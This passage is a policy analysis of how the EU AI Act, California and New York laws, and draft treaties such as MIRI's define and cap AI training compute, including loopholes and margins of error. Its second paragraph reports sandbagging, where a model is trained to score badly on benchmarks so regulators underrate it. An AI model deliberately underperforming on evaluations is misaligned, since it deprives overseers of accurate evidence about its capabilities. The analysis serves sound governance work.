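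Like the compute threshold, this one would need regular review. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend an update every six months, with a group of experts overseeing the choice of benchmarks. A benchmark stops being useful once every strong model gets nearly full marks. Choosing the reference model is also a policy decision, much like setting the compute threshold at 10^25.

Test scores are also easier to manipulate than compute. A provider can train a model to do badly on particular benchmarks, which researchers call sandbagging, or submit a different version from the one it sells. Erben and colleagues add that results can change with the wording of a prompt, and that a model may fail a test because the tester didn't know how to bring out its abilities. These problems make a low score weak evidence that a model is safe to leave out, though a high score is still good evidence that it belongs in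 the class. Benchmarks are therefore better suited to adding models below the compute threshold than to exempting models above it.

Designation is also slower than the compute presumption, because the duties begin only when the Commission informs the provider. By then the model may have been on the market for months. If the provider has published the parameters, people will already have copies that later safeguards cannot affect.

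The Commission also has to notice the model. Providers don't have to notify it of models below the threshold, so it depends on the scientific panel, public test results and its own monitoring. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the AI Office presented the act's advisory forum with a review of recent developments in AI capabilities and incidents. The newsletter also describes an open letter from The Future Society and other groups urging EU leaders to build the capacity to check what providers declare about compute and evaluation results. Better checks of test results would help with both designation and the threshold.

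Until the Commission publishes its list of models with systemic risk, outsiders can't tell how often it designates models below the threshold, or whether it does so based on capability or reach.

California and New York have no comparable procedure. If a developer trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and tests showed that it could help someone build a biological weapon, neither state could bring it under the frontier-model rules without changing its law. The similar-performance clause that legislators dropped from SB 1047 could have covered such a model.

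## Which parts of these definitions could a treaty capping training compute reuse?

A treaty that capped training compute could reuse most of the EU's rules on what to count, but hardly any of the tests that European and American laws use to choose which developers to regulate. In California, a developer can legally train a model with more than 10^26 operations, but it must give the state some documents. If a treaty capped training at the same number, that training run would put a government in breach of the treaty.

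### When crossing the line is a breach

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would cap training compute. The paper comes from the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until it is safe. Each party would promise not to carry out training above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's trigger threshold, and not to permit anyone in its jurisdiction to do so. If a company exceeded the cap, its government would therefore be in breach of the treaty. Other parties could respond with diplomacy and sanctions, and eventually by disrupting the project. No government has adopted the draft.

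Mistakes about a trigger threshold have fairly minor consequences. A company that isn't sure whether its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP can notify the European Commission anyway, which takes some staff time. Under a cap, a cautious company with the same doubt would not train the model.

Vague wording is also more dangerous in a treaty than in a domestic law. Within a country, a court or regulator eventually settles what a term means, and a company that guessed wrong usually pays a fine. Governments have no equivalent authority over them unless the treaty creates one, so two rivals that read a term differently may each conclude that the other is cheating. Scher and colleagues give this as a reason for numerical limits, citing the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which limited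 the displacement of warships. But a numerical limit prevents disputes only if the parties also agree on how to count what it covers.

A 5% error in estimating training compute might cause a Californian developer to file a report late. The same error near a treaty's cap can make a government that tried to comply look like a violator, or let one that deliberately exceeded the cap claim it made a mistake.

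Exceptions are also riskier under a treaty cap than under the EU AI Act. When the Commission exempts a model above 10^25 FLOP, the provider has fewer duties, and the Commission can reverse its decision if the facts change. An exception to a cap lets someone train the kind of model the treaty is meant to prevent, and rival governments will want the same permission.

### Which domestic rules carry over?

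| Domestic rule | Where it comes from | In a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Counting all operations equally | EU guidelines (not binding, but in use) | Carries over, with integer operations added |
| Adding up training stages | EU AI Act (in force), SB 53 (in effect), amended RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Carries over, but must work across companies and borders |
| Counting reused weights | EU guidelines | Carries over with changes |
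| Counting private synthetic data | EU guidelines | Carries over with changes |
| Reporting before training | EU AI Act | Carries over with changes |
| 30% margin of error | EU guidelines | Carries over with changes |
| One-third rule for modified models | EU guidelines | Fails |
| "Material modifications" | SB 53, amended RAISE Act | Fails |
| Rebuttable presumption | EU AI Act | Fails |
| Price test | SB 1047 (vetoed), RAISE Act as signed (replaced) | Fails |
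| Revenue test | SB 53, amended RAISE Act | Fails |
| Placing a model on a market | EU AI Act | Fails |

Counting every operation equally, whatever its number format, suits a treaty because governments don't have to agree on how to weight the formats. Each would want weights that favour its own chips. Counting low-precision operations for less would be especially risky. Under a formula of this kind that Erben and colleagues sketched for one very low-precision design, a developer could train a model of the same size on about 37 times as much data before reaching the cap. The EU's act counts only floating-point operations, so a treaty would do better to use the American phrase "integer or floating-point operations". It should also count a combined multiply-and-add as two operations, as in the Commerce Department's proposed rule, which never took effect.

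Adding up the compute from every stage of training matters more for a cap than for a trigger, because a government could otherwise allow any total by splitting the training into several runs. A treaty would also have to specify whose compute counts, which the American laws leave unclear. Suppose a laboratory in one country trains a model with 6 × 10^23 operations, and a laboratory in another trains it further with the same amount. Under a cap of 10^24, neither government has allowed a run above the cap, but the finished model took 1.2 × 10^24. The treaty should count all the compute that went into the model and hold the second government responsible, because the total crossed the cap in its territory. The second laboratory would then need a reliable record of the first one's compute, so the first would have to supply that record with the parameters.

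The compute used to train reused weights has to count for the same reason, but models older than the treaty raise a problem the EU never had to solve. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download many of them. If their original training counts in full, any further training breaches the cap. If it doesn't count, a developer can start from a model far above the cap and add as much training as the cap allows. These models need a separate limit on new training.

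The EU's exemption for public synthetic data is too broad for a treaty. Under a cap of 10^24 operations, a laboratory could spend 5 × 10^23 operations on generating data, publish the data, and still use the whole cap for training. The exemption should cover only public data generated by someone other than the developer, its partners or its government.

The EU's exemption for training a teacher model in distillation would matter less under a treaty, because every new teacher would also have to stay below the cap. The exemption would still be a problem for teachers trained before the treaty, some of which used more than a hundred times the training compute that MIRI's cap would allow.

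A treaty should leave out the exemption for recalculating activations to save memory. The exemption can lower the compute total by a quarter, and an inspector who measures how much computation the chips perform can't easily separate the repeated calculations from the rest.

### From notice to permission

In the EU, developers can give notice after a run has started. A treaty would need earlier notice, and someone would have to approve the run. Under MIRI's draft, a government must report every run above 10^22 FLOP before it starts and provide the training code, the data and an estimate of the total compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility must then both approve the run in writing.

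Requiring approval also means regulators don't have to judge a developer's intentions, because a permit can set a compute limit at which the run must stop. A developer that wants to continue has to apply again.

### Tests that don't survive the change

A treaty capping training compute could not reuse the one-third rule, because the rule's threshold rises with the original model's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 13 times MIRI's cap. The rule also helps decide which company takes on a provider's duties, whereas a treaty cap depends only on how much training the model has had.

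The term "material modifications" is too vague. A treaty could replace it with a fixed number of operations below which a training run need not be reported. Those small runs should still count toward the model's total, or a developer could split a large amount of training into unreported runs.

A rebuttable presumption would not work in a treaty capping training compute, because the best evidence against it is the finished model's test results, and the cap would prohibit finishing the model. Under MIRI's draft treaty, unauthorised development above the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence", and the definition includes no way to rebut this. The treaty's technical body could instead approve larger runs in advance for purposes such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations, unless the United States or China vetoed them.

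If a treaty capped the market price of the compute used in training, developers could use more compute whenever chips became cheaper. Governments would also have to agree on that price across countries with different subsidies and export controls. A cap that applied only to developers above a certain revenue would exempt start-ups, universities and military laboratories, none of which need revenue to train a powerful model.

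A treaty should not depend on whether a model is placed on a market, because a military model may never be. The physicist Anthony Aguirre points out in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that the EU AI Act exempts military AI. A treaty could instead adapt the scope of two American texts. New York's amended act covers models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, and a treaty could apply the same wording to a country's territory. The Commerce Department's proposed rule applied to American organisations and their foreign branches. A similar provision would prevent a company from escaping the cap by training abroad.

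### What a 30% margin costs

Under the European Commission's 30% margin, a developer that reports R could have a true total as high as 1.3 × R. To be sure of staying within a cap C, the developer needs

1.3 × R ≤ C, so R ≤ C ÷ 1.3 ≈ 0.77 × C

If the true total can be up to 30% above the reported figure, the reported figure must be at least 23% below the cap to ensure compliance. For a cap of 10^24, that is about 7.69 × 10^23. If reports use two significant figures, as EU notifications do, the highest acceptable figure is 7.6 × 10^23, because 7.7 × 10^23 × 1.3 is just over 10^24. Subtracting 30% from the cap would be stricter than necessary, since a report of 7.0 × 10^23 implies a true total of at most 9.1 × 10^23.

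If the estimate is exact, the developer leaves unused 23% of the compute the treaty allows. A model with 100 billion parameters could train on about 1.3 trillion tokens instead of 1.7 trillion, by the standard formula. If the true total is at the bottom of the range, the developer has used only 54% of the cap.

That is a modest price compared with the pace of research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, better methods make up for a factor of 1.3 in

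ln 1.3 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 0.24 years

or about three months.

If a treaty instead accepted any report up to the cap, true totals could reach 1.3 × 10^24. A government willing to exploit the margin of error would then effectively have a cap 30% higher than a careful government would. A treaty should therefore require the developer's reported total plus the margin of error to stay within the cap.

Even the lower figure guarantees compliance only if 30% is a firm limit, and the Commission asks only for the provider's best judgement. If 30% represents two standard deviations of a normal distribution, about one run in 44 reported at the safe maximum would still exceed the cap. The two standard estimation methods can differ by a factor of two, and to allow for an error that large, the reported figure could be no higher than half the cap.

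The full margin is needed only before training, when the developer is predicting the total. Once the run starts, inspectors can measure how much computation the chips have done. If that measurement is accurate to within 5%, the run can continue until the measured total reaches about 9.5 × 10^23 operations.

### How MIRI's draft defines the compute it caps

MIRI's draft defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters", including pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its FLOP count is either the total in the format the developer used or the 16-bit equivalent, "whichever is higher". Each 8-bit operation therefore counts as a full operation, as in the EU, but a 32-bit operation can count as more than one. The draft doesn't specify the conversion, but if one 32-bit operation equals two 16-bit ones, a run of 6 × 10^23 32-bit operations would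 count as 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP and exceed the cap.

The draft has several things in common with domestic law. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* adapts its reasons for using compute from Erben and colleagues' study for the EU. Like the revoked Executive Order 14110, the draft defines a computing cluster by its speed and the links between its machines. It would require any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to be in a monitored facility, whereas the order's reporting threshold was about 6,300 times as high.

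The draft also adds rules that none of the domestic laws has:

- Runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only training methods on an approved list.
- Governments must restrict research that would make AI training more efficient.
- A separate cap of 10^23 applies to post-training.
- The head of the treaty's technical body can change the thresholds at once in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China approve it.

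MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published in May, gives the same thresholds.

The main weakness in these definitions is that the caps apply to individual runs, and the draft has no clear rule for adding runs together. A developer could pre-train a new model with just under 10^24 FLOP and then do ten post-training runs of 9 × 10^22 each. The total would be almost 1.9 × 10^24, with no single run above its limit. Inspectors would have to approve each run and could refuse, but the draft sets no limit on the total to justify a refusal. Counting compute cumulatively, as the EU, California and New York do, would fix this.

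The separate post-training cap can also be too strict. If the developer in the earlier comparison had used a hundredth as much compute, it would have used 7.0 × 10^23 operations for pre-training and 2.5 × 10^23 for reinforcement learning. The total would be below 10^24, but the reinforcement learning would break the 10^23 cap because the draft defines post-training as any run after pre-training. Scher and colleagues explain in their notes that they intended this cap for models older than the treaty, so the definition should apply only to those models.

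Two kinds of compute that the EU counts appear to fall outside the draft's definition. Generating synthetic data with an existing model doesn't optimise any model's parameters, although inspectors would see the data when they reviewed the run. Averaging the parameters of several finished models probably isn't a training run either. If a developer merged ten models trained with 9 × 10^23 FLOP each, the EU's rule would give a total of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, while under the draft each model would be lawful and the merger wouldn't count.

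### Broader and looser definitions

Aguirre proposes counting far more, with a definition of "Training Compute" that includes every computation that could have affected the finished model, traced back until "a human has provided a significant change to the input". This includes training the base model behind a fine-tuned one, preparing data and training a teacher model. In the earlier distillation example, the student's total would rise from 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP under the EU's guidelines to about 1.1 × 10^26 under Aguirre's definition, because his includes the teacher's training. He excludes discarded trial models, much as the EU exempts compute that helps only through what people learn from it.

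Counting the teacher model's compute closes the distillation gap, but tracing every input would be very hard. Internet text now includes a lot of unedited AI output. Read literally, the definition adds the compute behind the models that produced this output to the total of any new model trained on it. Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP is high enough to allow for some of this added compute. With a cap of 10^24, one unedited page from a model above the cap could put a new model over it. The EU's exemption for public data, narrowed as described above, would solve most of this problem.

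Aguirre also wants to cap how fast AI systems run at 10^20 FLOP/s. None of the domestic laws limits the compute used to answer requests, even though using a lot of it can make up for less training.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) uses a much looser definition. Its draft bans systems above 10^24 FLOP and defines FLOP as "single-precision (32-bit) floating point operations". Developers now do much of their training in 16-bit or 8-bit formats, so on a literal reading most of their operations wouldn't count. The draft refers to the compute "required to develop" a system without listing any stages. It also bans possession and use, so existing models above the cap would become illegal, whereas MIRI would let people keep using them. The ban expressly covers both civilian and military development, which makes it clearer on that point than any domestic law.

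In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025) propose building the limit into chips, which could automatically stop a run before it exceeded the limit. They acknowledge that a developer could avoid this by dividing a large run into many small ones. A chip can measure its own work but not the training a model received elsewhere, so hardware limits would still depend on a cumulative definition of training compute and good records.

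The proposals also differ widely on the number. The figures for Al Ramiah and colleagues and for *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan by Miotti and others, come from a comparison in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026).

| Proposal | Cap on training (FLOP) | Oversight begins at (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti | 10^24 | 10^21 |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24, or 10^23 for post-training | 10^22 |
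| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | None given |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | 10^25 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 |

When Aguirre chose a cap of 10^27 operations, no developer had used that much training compute. Anthropic has since trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than a tenth of that, so the cap would leave developers a lot of room to go beyond today's models.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty that uses a compute threshold as a trigger rather than a cap. According to a summary, *New AI safety treaty paper out*, development above the threshold would require rigorous oversight, including audits of models and of information security. Such a treaty could reuse almost all of the EU's definitions, because crossing the threshold would remain lawful.

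### Objections to a cap

MIRI acknowledges that nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model. It proposes setting the cap well below the level of today's leading models, since a cap that is too high could be disastrous. But a low cap also prevents the training of useful, harmless models. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that compute may be most useful as a first filter. MIRI replies that capabilities become known only after training, when it may be too late to contain the model. This argument is strong if one dangerous model could cause irreversible harm, but much weaker if developers can test a new model safely before anyone uses it.

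Better training methods would also weaken the cap by reducing the compute needed for a given ability. The EU's trigger can rise with the leading models, but a cap has to track a fixed level of ability. If the compute needed for that level falls by two-thirds each year, a cap of 10^24 operations would have to drop to about 3.7 × 10^22 after three years to have the same effect.

A cap alone might slow that research, but probably not by much. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examined how many known improvements researchers could still have discovered under various limits, and concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically. MIRI's draft therefore also restricts research, a step that Scher and colleagues concede is controversial and normally a bad idea. A treaty without such restrictions would have to keep lowering its cap.

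Lower caps would restrict AI more, but they are harder to enforce because a government could secretly break them with a smaller facility. Koopmanschap and Barten found that data centres with about 10,000 H100s are mostly detectable if nobody is hiding them, but that detection becomes much harder below that size. At the EU's figures for speed and utilisation, 1,000 H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP in about 23 days, while 100,000 would need almost eight months to reach 10^27.

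Some countries might also refuse to join, then overtake those that stop. MIRI argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access could prevent this even if some countries didn't join. That depends on China and the United States both joining and then enforcing the treaty at home. *Local detours on a narrow path* uses examples from Chinese technology, finance and energy policy to argue that domestic enforcement can fail. It doubts that national AI regulators would be as independent of politicians as *A Narrow Path* assumes. Precise definitions can expose such a failure but can't make a government act. In the conference version of MIRI's proposal, Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) acknowledge that the political will for a treaty doesn't yet exist.

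### A model definition

A treaty could define and cap training compute as follows:

> A model's training compute is the number of integer or floating-point operations, at any precision, that anyone has used to train the model or generate its training data. Training includes every stage, the generation and scoring of the model's attempts in reinforcement learning, and the training of any earlier parameters that the model started from or that a developer merged into it. Operations used to generate data count even for rejected samples, but not if the data was already public and neither the developer, its partners nor its government helped generate it. Each operation counts once, and a combined multiply-and-add is two operations. No party may carry out or permit training that takes a model above the cap. Before each run, the developer must get approval for a maximum total that stays within the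 cap after adding the margin of error.

The phrase "integer or floating-point operations" comes from Executive Order 14110 (revoked) and also appears in SB 53 (in effect) and the amended RAISE Act (effective from 1 January 2027). The rule on multiply-and-add steps comes from the Commerce Department's proposal, which never took effect. The rule that compute from every stage is added together follows the EU AI Act (in force) and the two state laws. The rules on counting operations equally at any precision, on earlier and merged parameters, and on rejected samples come from the European Commission's guidelines. The public-data exemption also builds on those guidelines.

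No domestic law has an exact equivalent of "anyone", although New York treats people "acting in concert" as one person for a similar purpose. The approval rule follows MIRI's draft and is a stricter form of the EU's early notice. The last sentence keeps the EU's idea of a margin of error but counts the error against the developer.

Negotiators would still have to choose the cap and decide who may change it and how quickly. They would need a limit for further training of models that predate the treaty, since any additional training would otherwise put those models in breach. They would also have to decide whether a student model's total includes the compute used to train an older teacher model. Counting that compute would ban almost all distillation from today's leading models, but if it is left out, developers could pass on abilities that the cap no longer lets them create from scratch.

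The definition also covers specialised models, which mostly fall outside the EU's and the states' rules. A government that wants to train a very large model for weather forecasting or drug discovery would need an exemption, and its rivals would have to trust that the model can't do anything else.
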